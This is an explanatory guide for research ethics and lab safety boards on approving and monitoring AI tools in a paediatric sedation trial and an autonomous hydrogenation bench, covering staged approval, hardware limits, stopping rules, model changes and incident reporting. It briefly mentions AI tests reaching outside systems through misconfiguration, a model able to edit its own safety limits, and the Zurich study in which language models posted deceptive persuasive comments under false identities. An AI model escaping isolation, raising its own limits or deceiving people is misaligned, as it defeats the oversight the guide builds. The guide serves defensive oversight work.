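The summary from The Hastings Center warns of a "responsibility gap", in which heavy reliance on AI leaves no clear human responsible for the harm it causes. Proposal A could easily produce one. Suppose a child stops breathing after an overdose. The company could reasonably say that the hospital fine-tuned the model, the researchers that the anaesthetist chose the dose, and the anaesthetist that she relied on a tool the IRB had approved. The model can't be held to account, and Jimenez and colleagues describe an emerging consensus among scientific publishers that AI tools are "not answerable for the results".

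Legal liability depends on the country, the contracts and the facts of the case, so a board can't settle it in advance. But the board can require the protocol to list who has which duty.

- The lead researcher answers for the choice of tool, the accuracy of the application and the decision to halt the study.
- The supervisor answers for the checks she agreed to make, provided she had the time, information and authority to make them.
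- The vendor answers for the facts it supplied and for any written promise to leave the model unchanged.
- The institution answers for staffing and training, and for the care of anyone who is injured.

The results of the planted-error test affect how much blame the supervisor deserves. If competent anaesthetists miss a fifth of the dangerous doses in the test, the hospital knows before the trial starts that some will probably get through. When one does, it would be unfair to blame only the anaesthetist on duty, because the lead researcher and the hospital chose a design with that failure rate and the board accepted it.

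Under 45 CFR 46.116, a consent form may not ask participants to give up their legal rights or release anyone from liability for negligence. If a study poses more than minimal risk, the form must also explain whether compensation or medical treatment is available for injuries. The parents in Proposal A should therefore learn before they sign who would pay for their child's care if the child is injured.

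For Proposal B, the safety office can ask for a rota that names a chemist for every hour the bench runs. The team could not currently name one for the overnight hours, and the bench should not run during any hour without a named chemist.

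## Approving in stages, with limits and stopping rules

A board can approve the first part of a project and postpone its decision on the rest. For an untested tool, this is often better than approving or rejecting the whole application, because the team can collect much of the missing evidence before anyone's safety depends on the AI.

### The three-stage framework

*Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* (Eto, Miller and colleagues, 2026) divides a project into three stages according to how close the AI's output comes to affecting people. It builds on medical software guidance, which separates studies that gather evidence without affecting patients from studies that change their care.

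- **Discovery:** the team trains the model, usually on existing data. The board looks at where the data came from, whether they represent the people the tool is for, and whether their use has proper consent. At the end, the researchers may not claim that the tool works in practice.
- **Translation:** people rate or compare the model's outputs, but no output may influence a decision or enter an official record. The board's approval letter should list the controls that prevent this. For clinical studies, the board also decides at this stage whether the software is a medical device.
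- **Deployment:** the outputs influence real decisions. The board checks that people can override the AI, that participants know about it, and that the team has a plan for switching it off. It also requires a monitoring plan with thresholds, fixed in advance, for changing, suspending or ending the study.

Before any of this, the applicants write down what the AI does, for whom, in what setting, and which decisions it must not be used for. In one example from Eto and colleagues, a program outlines tumours on scans for surgeons, and its statement rules out using it in emergencies or on children. A similar statement for the model in Proposal A would have shown the board at once that the team had built it for adults.

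The University of Washington applies the framework one stage at a time. Approval of one stage does not allow the team to begin the next. For each further stage, researchers must submit a new application or a modification, with an updated AI form.

At least 21 institutions have adopted or adapted the framework, according to Eto and colleagues, and *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls it an emerging gold standard. Like the evidence for Eto's reference tool, the evidence for the framework is limited because it consists mostly of reviewers saying they feel more confident.

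The staged framework from Eto and colleagues fits laboratory work badly. They wrote it for AI that is developed with human data and may affect human participants, and Proposal B involves neither. The stages also don't reflect the danger at a robot bench, which depends on how much hydrogen is in the vessel and how hot it gets. A model that runs one-millilitre reactions and a model that runs one-litre reactions would both be in the deployment stage. The translation stage is hard to apply too, because it relies on events that happen whatever the model suggests, such as a child's scan. If nobody runs a reaction, there is no result to compare with the model's prediction.

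### A sequence for untested tools

The sequence below keeps separate approvals and adds a stage for low-hazard cases, so that it can also cover laboratory equipment. It is a proposal for studies in Tiers 3 and 4. A Tier 1 study doesn't need it, and most Tier 2 studies could start with supervised use.

| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | What the AI may do | Who decides on the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
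| Simulation or past cases | A full description of the system and a hazard analysis | Produce outputs for old records or simulated equipment | One experienced board member or the safety officer |
| Silent run | Results from several hundred past cases or simulated runs, with dangerous errors counted separately | Receive live data and record outputs that nobody acts on | The full board, or the safety office with its advisers |
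| Supervised use on low-hazard cases | The silent-run results, a planted-error test of the supervisors, working equipment limits and a stopping rule | Advise or plan, with a person approving each output | The same body, after a report from someone outside the team |
| Wider use | Results from supervised use, with every halt explained | Take on harder cases or work with less supervision, as the approval specifies | The same body, for each extension |

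Before each stage begins, the board should write down the results that would justify moving to the next. By the time a tool has passed two stages, the team has spent a year on it and the board members know the team, so a disappointing result can easily look good enough.

Each expansion of use should change only one thing. If a hospital moves from older children to toddlers in the same month that it stops requiring a second opinion, and dangerous doses then become more common, nobody will know which change was responsible.

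*Safe-SDL* describes a similar progression for laboratories, with six levels of autonomy. A system typically needs hundreds of operations without an incident before it moves from continuous human monitoring to independent work within strict limits. After an incident, it automatically returns to a lower level until someone has found and corrected the cause. Hundreds is a sensible order of magnitude, given that even 300 clean cases allow an error rate of 1 per cent, but the operations have to be of the kind the system will do next.

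Staging takes time, and a team competing with other laboratories will resent it. But AI can already propose discoveries faster than people can verify them, according to Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) in *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, a research roadmap published by Oak Ridge National Laboratory. If they are right, a few weeks of supervised reactions will delay Proposal B less than the team fears, because someone would have had to check the results anyway.

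### Running the AI silently

Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, has carried out a silent run large enough to serve as a model for Proposal A. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a program that predicted on admission how long each child would stay and stored the prediction where clinicians couldn't see it. The run covered 1,052 admissions between January and June 2024, and the researchers then compared the predictions with the actual lengths of stay.

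They had an easier task than the hospital in Proposal A would, because anyone can look up the length of a stay later. When the outcome can't be measured, *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring something closely related to it. For a dosing model, the blind grading by outside anaesthetists described earlier would work.

A silent run can measure more than accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, which concerns a different kind of drug choice, recommends a silent run of a locked model before it influences care. The team should record how often data are missing, how long the model takes to produce an output, how it performs in each subgroup and how often patients fall outside the group it can support. That last count matters particularly in an untested domain. If a fifth of the children at the hospital take a medicine that never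 appears in the fine-tuning data, the trial should exclude those children.

Boards will have to set most of these requirements themselves. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review which found that researchers use different names for silent runs, report them in different ways and have no formal guidance. Applicants who propose "shadow testing" should therefore state who can see the outputs, how many cases the team will collect and who will score them. Ideally, the scorers would see each output only after the scan. Otherwise, a researcher who notices that the model has correctly flagged a danger would have to choose between spoiling the test and leaving a child at risk.

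A silent run can often have a lighter review because nobody acts on the outputs. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British study in which the hospital trust's governance teams could approve the silent phase as a service evaluation. The results later went into the AI's safety documents. Privacy still needs attention, as in Proposal A, where live records would go to a company's servers even though the company's model would not affect anyone's care.

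A silent run leaves out the staff's response to the AI, so it can't directly establish even whether a tool reduces their workload, a limit that *High Time for Pathology AI* notes for pathologists. The hospital in Proposal A therefore also needs the planted-error test.

### Simulating the bench

On a robot bench, a simulation can partly replace a silent run. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that keeps a digital copy of the robot's workspace, including each container's position and the volume of liquid in it. Every block of commands must run on the copy before the robot receives it. In one test, the AI tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips span at least 72.0 millimetres and the trough is 71.2 millimetres long, so the simulator rejected the command and the AI used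 seven tips instead.

A second test exposed a gap in the simulator, which tracked volumes but didn't model how a dense liquid settles. The AI planned a series of dilutions, each of which should have halved the concentration of a dye. The commands were physically possible, so the robot carried them out, but about 70 per cent of the dye carried over at each step instead of 50. The AI suspected poor mixing. A person who watched video taken from the side found that the tips had been working at the very bottom of the wells, where the dense dye collected, and that some were pressed against the floor and partly blocked.

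Delley and colleagues have tested the system only with dye and water. Harmless liquids are a good choice for a first physical run, and the team in Proposal B could do something similar by running the model's plans with solvent alone and nitrogen in place of hydrogen. That would test the valves, the seals and the order of the commands, but not how much heat the reactions release, because no reactions would take place.

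### Limits the model cannot change

Once an experiment uses real materials, the board needs limits that hold even when the model's plan is bad. The most important one restricts what the model can access. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), an AI agent chooses measurements within limits that a researcher has approved, but it can't contact the instrument directly or change the limits. The laboratory's own software checks and logs each request. The agent still identified the best oxidant and the best amount of it in a physical chemistry screen, and an independent analysis of the data produced the same ranking. One screen is not much evidence, but it suggests that a team can restrict an agent's permissions without making it useless.

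*PUDA* (2026) describes another way to limit what the agent controls. The agent picks a named command and supplies the numbers, while code that people have reviewed controls the device. The agent can't rewrite that code during an experiment, and it can be made to wait for a person's approval before it heats a reactor or applies a voltage. In Proposal B, by contrast, the model can edit the file that contains its own temperature and pressure limits.

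Applicants often mix limits the equipment enforces with rules they have only given to the AI. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), about a language model that runs a coating machine, separates the two. The machine's interlocks, which block unsafe actions, apply equally to the AI and to a person at the control panel. But the limits on how fast the power may rise and how long a run may last are project policy, which the interlocks don't enforce. The developers also haven't tested the safety layer against deliberate attempts to break it. A board should ask for one list of the limits the equipment enforces and another of the rules given to the AI, and treat everything on the second list as advice the AI could ignore.

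For a chemical reaction, the most useful limits are on quantity and concentration, because they restrict the worst outcome even when nobody knows how fast the reaction runs. Suppose a hydrogenation releases 120 kilojoules per mole and a litre of solvent takes 2 kilojoules to warm by one degree. If all the cooling failed, a solution with one mole per litre could heat itself by 120 ÷ 2 = 60°C. At a tenth of that concentration, the rise would be 6°C. The calculation still needs the heat released per mole, which a chemist can measure on a small sample, and it assumes that the extra warmth doesn't set off a second reaction. *Safe-SDL* likewise recommends choosing conditions under which even a complete cooling failure does no damage, a principle engineers call inherent safety.

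Limits on temperature and pressure depend on sensors. If the automatic cut-off reads the same thermometer as the model, one badly placed probe will give both a wrong temperature. The cut-off in Proposal B should have its own probe and pressure gauge, wired to it directly. Xu and colleagues point out that a change in a reading can come from the sample, from drift in the apparatus or from the measurement itself, so two sensors of different kinds are better than two of the same kind.

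Sensors may not detect that someone has put the wrong bottle in the rack. In *La Agente Óptima* (2026), the technician has to correct an on-screen table until it matches the vials in the machine, then confirm it under their own name. The AI can't reach this screen over the network. The system also starts in a dry-run mode, and a person has to change a setting before it can operate any equipment.

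Switching everything off in an emergency can make a reaction worse, so the emergency stop in Proposal B should cut the heater and close the hydrogen supply but leave the cooling and the fume hood running. The stop should not depend on the computer that the model uses. Someone should press it during a test with the AI running, while the safety officer watches. Some processes are too fast for anyone to stop with a button. *Safe-SDL* gives the example of a heating method that exceeds 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. The bench needs a relief valve however good its software is, because the valve works without a person or a computer.

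The logs should record what the model received, what it requested, what the equipment did and what the sensors read, so that an investigator can reconstruct each decision. The system that Delley and colleagues built also keeps synchronised video, without which the dilution error might have gone unexplained. The model must not be able to alter the logs, and a copy should go to a computer outside the laboratory.

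In 2026, AI developers' own tests reached outside computer systems because of misconfiguration, so a board should ask for evidence that someone has checked the isolation, not just designed it. For Proposal B, the simplest solution is to disconnect the bench from the internet and have a person download the papers the model needs.

### What a control barrier function guarantees

Most of these limits block single commands. *Safe-SDL* also uses control barrier functions, which govern how quickly a system may approach a limit. As explained earlier, engineers write a function *h* that is zero or more while the laboratory is safe from a particular hazard. A common form of the rule is

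d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*

Here *h* is the remaining safety margin, d*h*/d*t* is its rate of change, and γ is a positive number that the engineers choose. The margin may shrink, but the maximum rate at which it may do so falls as the margin gets smaller.

Suppose the liquid must stay below 100°C, so that *h* is 100 minus the temperature, and γ is 0.1 per minute. At 60°C the margin is 40 degrees, and the temperature may rise by up to 4 degrees a minute. At 90°C it may rise by only 1 degree a minute, and at 100°C it may not rise at all. If the rule always holds, the margin after *t* minutes is at least its starting value multiplied by *e*<sup>−γ*t*</sup>, which never reaches zero, so the temperature never crosses the limit, whatever the AI requests.

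This guarantee is stronger than any number of successful test runs could provide. It requires the reaction data discussed earlier, which Proposal B lacks, as well as accurate sensors and equipment powerful enough to carry out the commands. If the reaction at 90°C heats the liquid by 3 degrees a minute even with the heater off and the cooling on full, no command will satisfy the rule.

*Safe-SDL* combines the rule with a fixed sequence for each operation. The software locks the equipment, simulates the command, checks the result against the limits and only then lets the robot act. In the paper's example, an AI proposes adding all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts a spike to 300°C, the software rejects the command, and the AI plans to add the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes instead. *Safe-SDL* acknowledges that new reactions may require cautious assumptions and tighter limits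 until someone has measured them, and it leaves results from real deployments to future versions.

The guarantee covers only hazards for which someone has written a function. *Safe-SDL* describes an automated synthesis that made an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the intended compound. The mass spectrometer couldn't distinguish them, so the system continued with the next steps and ended with a mixture. The error mainly spoiled the science, but no limit on temperature or pressure would have caught it, and another by-product might have been toxic or explosive. Similarly, the filter in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) protects a physics apparatus by enforcing limits such as a cap on radio-frequency power, but its developers don't intend it to judge whether the experiment is sensible.

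A board can check this without following the mathematics by asking which function, if any, covers each hazard in the applicants' table. Proposal B would have functions for temperature and pressure, but probably none for a dropped vial.

### Working out a stopping rule

A stopping rule specifies in advance which results require the experiment to halt. Setting the rule in advance matters because, once the experiment is under way, a team can nearly always find a reason to treat a dangerous suggestion as an exception.

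Suppose the board in Proposal A requires a halt if the model makes two dangerous suggestions in the first 100 cases. If the true rate of dangerous suggestions is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of a halt is one minus the chance of seeing none or exactly one:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup> − 100*p*(1 − *p*)<sup>99</sup>

The chance of a halt is 1 − 0.366 − 0.370, or 26 per cent, for a tool with a true rate of 1 per cent. For a tool with a rate of 5 per cent, the chance is 96 per cent, and half the time the halt would come within the first 34 cases. The table compares this rule with a stricter and a looser one.

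| True rate of dangerous suggestions | Halt at one | Halt at two | Halt at three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% |
| 1% | 63% | 26% | 8% |
| 2% | 87% | 60% | 32% |
| 5% | 99% | 96% | 88% |

Any stopping rule will sometimes halt a good tool and sometimes let a bad one continue. Halting at three errors would rarely interrupt a tool with a 1 per cent error rate, but it would let a tool with a 2 per cent rate finish about two times in three. Halting at one error stops nearly all the bad tools, but it also interrupts one in ten of those with a 0.1 per cent rate. Whether 26 per cent is too many halts depends on whether the board can accept a 1 per cent error rate. If it can't, the greater concern is that an unacceptable tool finishes the other 74 per cent of the time. Completing 100 cases without a halt is therefore not enough to justify wider use.

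The count should include dangerous suggestions that the anaesthetist caught, because they show how the model is performing before anyone is hurt. It should also include those she missed, so a second anaesthetist needs to review every suggestion, preferably on the same day. If the reviewers notice only four in five dangerous suggestions, the chance of halting a tool with a 5 per cent rate falls from 96 to 91 per cent.

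The board also has to decide whether to continue the count or restart it after the hundredth child. If the count continues to 200, the rule has a 60 per cent chance of halting a tool with a 1 per cent rate. If the count restarts, the chance is 46 per cent. Restarting makes sense when the second hundred are a different group, such as younger children, because the earlier results don't describe them well.

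An experiment should halt after one case of severe harm. If a child stops breathing after a dose the model suggested, waiting for a second case would risk another child's life to get a better estimate of an error rate. Proposal B should likewise halt the first time a vessel exceeds its rated pressure, even if the relief valve works and nobody is hurt.

A rule that halts the trial after one breathing problem could stop it even when the model is not at fault, because sedation sometimes causes breathing problems in ordinary care. If that happened to one child in 100, there would be about two such events on average in a trial of 200 children, even with a perfect model. The trial should therefore pause while an anaesthetist from outside the team examines whether the model's dose could have contributed. It should resume if the board, not the researchers, decides that the dose did not contribute.

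### Two model decisions

The board should state in its letter what the team may do now, what it may not do, and what would change the board's decision. For Proposal A, the IRB could write the following.

> We approve a test of the model on past cases, but not the trial. Before any data leave the hospital, the company must agree in writing to keep the model's version fixed and not to retain the children's records or train on them. Otherwise the hospital must run a model on its own computers. The test must cover at least 300 children, with enough in each age band, and the team must test the parent model on the same cases. If the test meets these requirements and finds no dangerous dose, one of our members may allow a silent run covering at least another 300 children. During that run, no one treating a child can see the model's dose, and two anaesthetists from another hospital grade the doses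 without knowing their source. An application for the trial must include the silent-run results, a test of whether the anaesthetists catch planted errors, and the FDA's decision, because we consider the model a significant-risk device. The trial must begin with 100 children aged six to twelve who have no other serious illness, and each anaesthetist must write down her own dose before seeing the model's. The trial halts at two dangerous suggestions or one serious breathing problem. We set these conditions because nobody has tested the model on children, and an overdose could kill a child. The hospital can gather most of the missing evidence without exposing anyone to that risk.

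If the hospital sedates ten children a week for scans, the silent run will take about seven months. The applicants may find that too long, and the board could shorten the run by letting a second hospital join.

For Proposal B, the safety office should refuse the application but leave the team a way back.

> We refuse permission for the model to run hydrogenations under pressure because it has no record with these reactions, it can raise its own limits, and nobody would be present if a vessel overheated. The team may continue to test its plans on a computer that has no connection to the robot. A chemist with experience of this work may plan, run and attend small, dilute hydrogenations on the bench, and measure the heat they release. The team records the model's plan for each one but does not use it. A new application must show that the model stays locked for the whole stage and cannot change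 any limit, and that a relief valve and a hardware cut-off with its own sensors protect each vessel. It must show that the bench has no internet connection, that someone outside the team has checked this, and that the quantities are small enough that a complete cooling failure would not burst a vessel. It must also show that the team has compared the adapted model's refusals and hazard knowledge with its parent's, that a named chemist approves each plan and stays until the reaction has finished, and that work halts the first time a vessel exceeds its pressure or temperature limit. We will consider overnight work only after several hundred attended reactions of the same kind.

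The refusal applies only to this plan, and the research could still be approved. If the chemist's measurements show that the reactions release little heat at these concentrations, the team will have a much better case within a few weeks.

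## Changes, monitoring and incidents after approval

An approval covers the system described to the board, but that system can change soon afterward. Even if the model's weights stay the same, the team may add new tools, as in the Ginkgo work, or move to different patients or materials.

Under US rules for research on people (45 CFR 46.108), researchers must keep to the approved study until the IRB approves a change, unless they need to act sooner to remove an immediate hazard to participants. The hospital in Proposal A could therefore switch off a malfunctioning model immediately and tell the IRB afterwards. It would need IRB approval before switching on a replacement, because an anaesthetist can choose the doses without a model.

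For biological work, NIH's draft policy would require the IBC or its delegate to approve any change that might affect the original biosafety assessment before the work goes ahead. An approval would last up to three years, which can be longer than a model stays available. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and will remove it from its API in December 2026.

### Which changes need approval

The MRCT Center's questions on what it calls algorithm stability cover whether the AI is locked, updated from time to time or always learning, and whether its adaptation has limits. They also cover what prevents changes to a locked model, who audits updates to an adaptive one, how the team will assess the effect of new data on participants' risk, and whether the IRB will hear about changes and review them. The IRB should decide in advance which levels of risk will trigger an amendment and a new review.

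The applicants in Proposal A would struggle to say what keeps the model locked, because so far they only intend to keep it locked. The team in Proposal B could describe its weekly retraining accurately but would still be unable to say what limits apply to it.

The table below shows one way for a board to sort changes. "Log" means the team records the change where the board can inspect it. "Report" means the team tells the board within five working days and carries on working. "Approve first" means the team waits for the board's approval before making the change.

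| What changes | Log | Report | Approve first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's service | A brief outage | Notice of a future retirement, or an update to the software around the model | A different model version |
| Fine-tuning | A new version trained for later and kept out of the experiment | An error found in the original training data | Any new weights used in the experiment |
| Instructions | A spelling correction on the staff's screen | New wording that leaves the task and the test results the same | A new task, or a change to what the model should refuse |
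| Tools and data sources | A backup copy of an approved database | A routine update to that database | A new tool, device, account or kind of data |
| Population or material | Ordinary variation within the approved group | Far more toddlers than the team expected | A new age group, drug or class of reaction |

Borderline cases turn on whether the tests in the application still describe the system. If the team can't tell, it should ask for approval.

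Researchers will object that amendments take weeks, and if a board demands a full meeting for every reworded instruction, teams will soon stop mentioning these changes. One experienced member can review most small changes, as the NIH draft would allow for minor amendments, and a Tier 1 study needs only the log. Huang also advises applicants to separate work under the current protocol from later work that will need an amendment, which at least gives the board notice of the change.

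### The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, disclosed that University of Zurich researchers had tested AI persuasion on its members without telling them. Over about four months, the researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models. Some accounts used false identities, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments.

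According to the university's statement to the press, the ethics committee of its Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had reviewed the project beforehand. The project had four parts, one of which would use chatbots in online forums. The committee told the researchers that this part was exceptionally challenging and advised them to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The university added that such assessments are recommendations with no legal force, and that the researchers themselves are responsible for carrying out the project.

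The moderators also reported that the committee had considered arguments based on values, but that the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again. For these, the researchers used a second language model to guess a member's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from past posts, and the first model to choose an argument based on those guesses. The researchers defended the study as important for understanding malicious uses of AI, and said that one of them had checked every comment before posting it.

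If the moderators' account is right, the change was large, because the model had a new task and a new kind of data, either of which belongs in the last column of the table. The committee also had a different harm to consider, since profiling strangers invades their privacy even if nobody changes their mind. Human checking did not address this harm, because a researcher who reads a comment for offensive content can approve it without asking whether anyone should have compiled the profile behind it.

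But a rule about amendments would not have been enough, because the researchers ignored advice the committee had already given on the original plan, and the committee had no power to enforce it. A board whose opinions are only advisory should ask the university to make funding or access to data depend on meeting its conditions. It should also check any conditions that are easy to check. In this case, one message to the moderators would have shown that the forum did not allow the experiment.

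Afterwards, the university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, according to the moderators. The committee at first thought blocking publication would be disproportionate, because it considered the findings important and the risks minimal. After public criticism, the university announced an investigation and said the researchers had decided not to publish. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before researchers experiment on them.

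### When the provider changes or withdraws the model

The Zurich researchers chose their change, but a team that rents its model from a company may have no choice and may not notice. The effect of a change can also depend on how a study accesses the model. From 14 October 2026, GPT-5.5 is no longer an option in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, for people who sign in through a subscription. Software that calls the model through OpenAI's programming interface (API) can continue to use it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*. If two hospitals had told their boards that they use GPT-5.5, one through a ChatGPT subscription and the other through the API, only the first would lose the model mid-study.

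OpenAI removed GPT-5.4 from Codex in the same way on 31 August, a month after the notice. It told customers to update their saved settings, custom agents and scheduled tasks before that date (OpenAI, 2026). A laboratory might use a scheduled task to run an approved experiment overnight, so a technician who followed this sensible advice could switch control of the experiment to an untested model.

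A model can also change while keeping its name. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* (2026) describes a change to how one version writes. Even a change in readability could affect safety, because an anaesthetist may accept a wrong dose more readily if the explanation beside it is easier to follow.

OpenAI promises more warning before it shuts down API models, with at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but preview models may get as little as two weeks. Safety or legal concerns can shorten any of these periods. A fine-tuned model shuts down with the model it was built on. OpenAI is also closing its self-service fine-tuning, and existing customers can't start new training after 6 January 2027. A team that retrained a model every week on that service would have to stop then, even if its safety office had approved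 further retraining.

If the supplier in Proposal A also gave six months' notice and announced a retirement on the first day of the seven-month silent run, the model would be withdrawn before the run ended. The hospital would then have evidence about a model that nobody could use. To avoid this, the hospital may be able to buy longer access from the supplier, as OpenAI sometimes allows, or it can run a model on its own computers, where no one else can retire it.

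The protocol for a study with a hosted model should therefore provide for the following.

- The exact version and route. A dated name such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 is better than a name ending in "latest", which a provider can attach to a newer model.
- The date until which the provider has agreed to keep that version, compared with the planned end of the study.
- A block on automatic replacement. If the approved version doesn't respond, the software should return an error instead of trying another model.
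- What happens without the AI. In Proposal A, the anaesthetist doses as usual. On a robot bench, the current reaction finishes under its hardware limits and no new one begins.
- How the team will qualify a successor, including the tests it must pass and the stage at which it will start.
- Separate analysis of the results from each version, because an average over two models describes neither.

A daily check can detect some unannounced changes. The hospital could run 50 past cases through the model often enough to learn how much its answers normally vary, then run them again each morning. If an update altered the dose in 5 per cent of cases, the chance that at least one of the 50 would show it is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or 92 per cent. If it altered only 1 per cent, the chance falls to about 40 per cent. The check will catch a swapped model but can miss a small change that affects a few unusual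 children, so it does not replace the provider's written promise.

### What to measure during the study

Drift can also make a model less accurate, even when nobody has changed the model. In Proposal A, the hospital might open a heart unit and start scanning sicker children. In Proposal B, a new batch of catalyst might be more active than the last.

| What to measure | Proposal A | Proposal B, once a model plans attended reactions | How often |
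|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Version name and the 50 reference cases | Version name and a set of reference plans | Daily |
| Inputs | Ages, diagnoses, other medicines and missing weights | Catalyst batches, solvents and sensor calibration | Weekly |
| Outputs | Suggested dose per kilogram in each age band | Planned temperature, pressure and quantity | Weekly |
| Human response | Suggestions the anaesthetist changed, and why | Plans the chemist rejected, and why | Every case, with a weekly total |
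| Results | Breathing problems, extra doses and failed scans | Measured heat and pressure, compared with the plan | Every case |

Drift usually shows in the AI's inputs and in how people respond to its suggestions before anyone is hurt. Suppose anaesthetists override the AI in 10 of the first 100 cases and then in 10 of the next 50. If the underlying rate were still 10 per cent, a batch of 50 would contain ten or more overrides only about 2.5 per cent of the time. The team then has good reason to read those ten cases, but the increase does not prove drift, particularly if the team checks many measures each week, because some will look unusual by chance.

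A fall in overrides is harder to interpret, because the model may have improved or the anaesthetists may have stopped checking. Repeating the planted-error test on past cases would distinguish the two, and the hospital should do this at least once during the trial.

In the lab, the team can run the same well-understood reaction every Monday, planned by a person. If its temperature curve changes, the cause is probably a sensor, a reagent or the cooling, and the team can check those before attributing the change to the model.

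The most useful records are of suggestions that a person overrode. If anaesthetists catch four in five dangerous doses, there will be about four near misses for every dangerous dose that reaches a child. A hospital that recorded only injuries would miss all four. Each entry should give the model's suggestion, what the person did instead, the reason, and whether the suggestion met the application's definition of a dangerous error. At the end of a busy operating list, more staff will give a reason if they can choose from a short menu than if they have to fill in an empty box. Staff also need to know that an entry won't count against them, or they will correct the dose without recording it.

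The lead researcher should see the figures weekly. Because she has an interest in the study's success, someone outside the team should also see them every 25 cases or every month, whichever comes first, and be able to contact the board directly. The board needs only a summary at the end of each stage and immediate notice of anything that triggers the stopping rule.

If the performance figures get worse, the MRCT Center suggests a new IRB review or a return to an earlier version that performed acceptably. The team can return to an earlier version only if it kept a copy, and the provider of a hosted model may have deleted that version.

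### Which incidents the rules capture

For research on people, 45 CFR 46.108 requires prompt reports to the IRB of unanticipated problems that involve risks to participants or others. If the AI counts as an investigational device, 21 CFR 812.150 gives researchers at most ten working days to report an unanticipated adverse effect.

Federal guidance treats a problem as "unanticipated" only if it goes beyond what the protocol and consent form describe. The consent form for Proposal A warns that the model's dose may be too high, so the hospital could argue that a dangerous suggestion is an anticipated event, especially if the anaesthetist caught it. A more candid application therefore reduces what the general rule requires the team to report. The board should close this gap by making reports of dangerous suggestions a condition of approval.

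Biological laboratories have more detailed rules, which depend partly on the biosafety level, ranging from 1 to 4 (the strictest containment). NIH's comparison of the current guidelines with the August 2026 draft shows that the draft would reduce the reporting of minor events to NIH but greatly increase what is published.

| Event | Current guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Overt exposure at level 2 | Immediate report to NIH | To NIH if it needs treatment specific to the agent, beyond basic first aid; otherwise local |
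| Potential exposure at level 3 or 4 | Immediate report to NIH | To NIH |
| Confirmed or potential infection acquired in the laboratory | To NIH within 30 days if significant, sooner for certain exposures | To NIH |
| Bite, scratch or escape by a research animal at level 1 or 2 | To NIH within 30 days if significant | Local, unless it meets another test for reporting to NIH |
| Work without the required IBC approval | To NIH within 30 days as a violation | To NIH |
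| Public access | On request under freedom-of-information law | Posted on the institution's website |

Under the draft, events reported to NIH would require notice within 24 hours or as soon as the institution learns of them, and a full report within 30 days. The IBC would handle local events itself. The institution would have to post both kinds of report, with permitted redactions, and keep them online for at least five years. Minor spills of low-risk agents generally need no report if staff clean them up properly and containment holds.

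An AI could cause a reportable event without hurting anyone. If the AI chose an experiment the IBC had not approved and the robot ran it, the draft would require the institution to report the unapproved work to NIH, whatever the biosafety level.

Neither set of rules covers a dangerous AI suggestion that someone catches before it is carried out. If a technician refuses a model's instruction to open a tube of bacteria outside the safety cabinet, there has been no exposure, release or violation, so nobody has to report it to NIH or even to the IBC. A less experienced technician in another laboratory might get the same instruction from the same model the next day and follow it.

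The draft counts one type of near miss as an incident. At levels 3 and 4, a potential release after an equipment failure qualifies even if the backup systems worked. The draft would also create a national centre to which institutions could send confidential reports of near misses. NIH could not use these reports for enforcement or funding decisions unless the incident led to an infection or a release into the environment. A refused AI instruction would be well suited to such a report, but reporting would be voluntary.

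Proposal B has even less to rely on. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires employers to report a worker's death within eight hours, and a hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye within 24 hours. This rule would not require them to report a vessel that vented hydrogen into an empty room.

A board can fill the gap by requiring the team to report every suggestion that meets the application's definition of dangerous, even if nobody acted on it. The report goes to the lead researcher the same day and to the board within five working days. It gives the model's version, the input, the output, who noticed the problem and how. Less serious overrides stay in the weekly totals, which should limit paperwork. The team should also tell the provider and any other site that uses the model, so that they can look for the same fault. If the incident concerns misuse, the public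 version of the report should leave out anything that would help someone repeat it.

### Suspending and restarting

Anyone on shift should be able to stop the AI without asking permission. Even if the stopping rule hasn't been met, the board should require a suspension if there is an unapproved change, a model version the team can't identify, a gap in the logs, or a shift without the named supervisor. In Proposal A, suspending the model need not delay any scans. If an IRB suspends a study, 45 CFR 46.113 requires it to give its reasons and report the suspension promptly to the researcher and the institution, among others.

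After an incident, the team should first preserve the evidence by saving the logs, the exact model version and its instructions. It should not retrain the model yet, because that could remove the fault before anyone understands it. If a provider hosts the model, the team should ask it in writing to keep that version available for the investigation.

The team then tries to reproduce the error. Language models can answer the same question differently, so one correct answer on a second attempt proves little. If the team sends the original case 100 times and the dangerous dose never returns, the true rate for that case could still be as high as 3 per cent. The error may also have come from outside the model, such as from a wrong patient weight in the hospital's records, and repeating the case with the correct weight would show that.

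The board, not the team, decides whether to restart, and for a significant-risk device that the sponsor stopped because of unreasonable risk, 21 CFR 812.46 requires FDA approval as well. Before it agrees, the board should have:

- an explanation of the cause that someone outside the team has checked;
- a correction, treated as a change that needs approval;
- a clean result on new test cases, and not only on the case that failed;
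- confirmation that the version in use is the one tested;
- a decision on what to tell participants, including those who have already taken part.

The study should restart one stage below the one where it stopped. If Proposal A halted during the trial, the corrected model would go back to a silent run.

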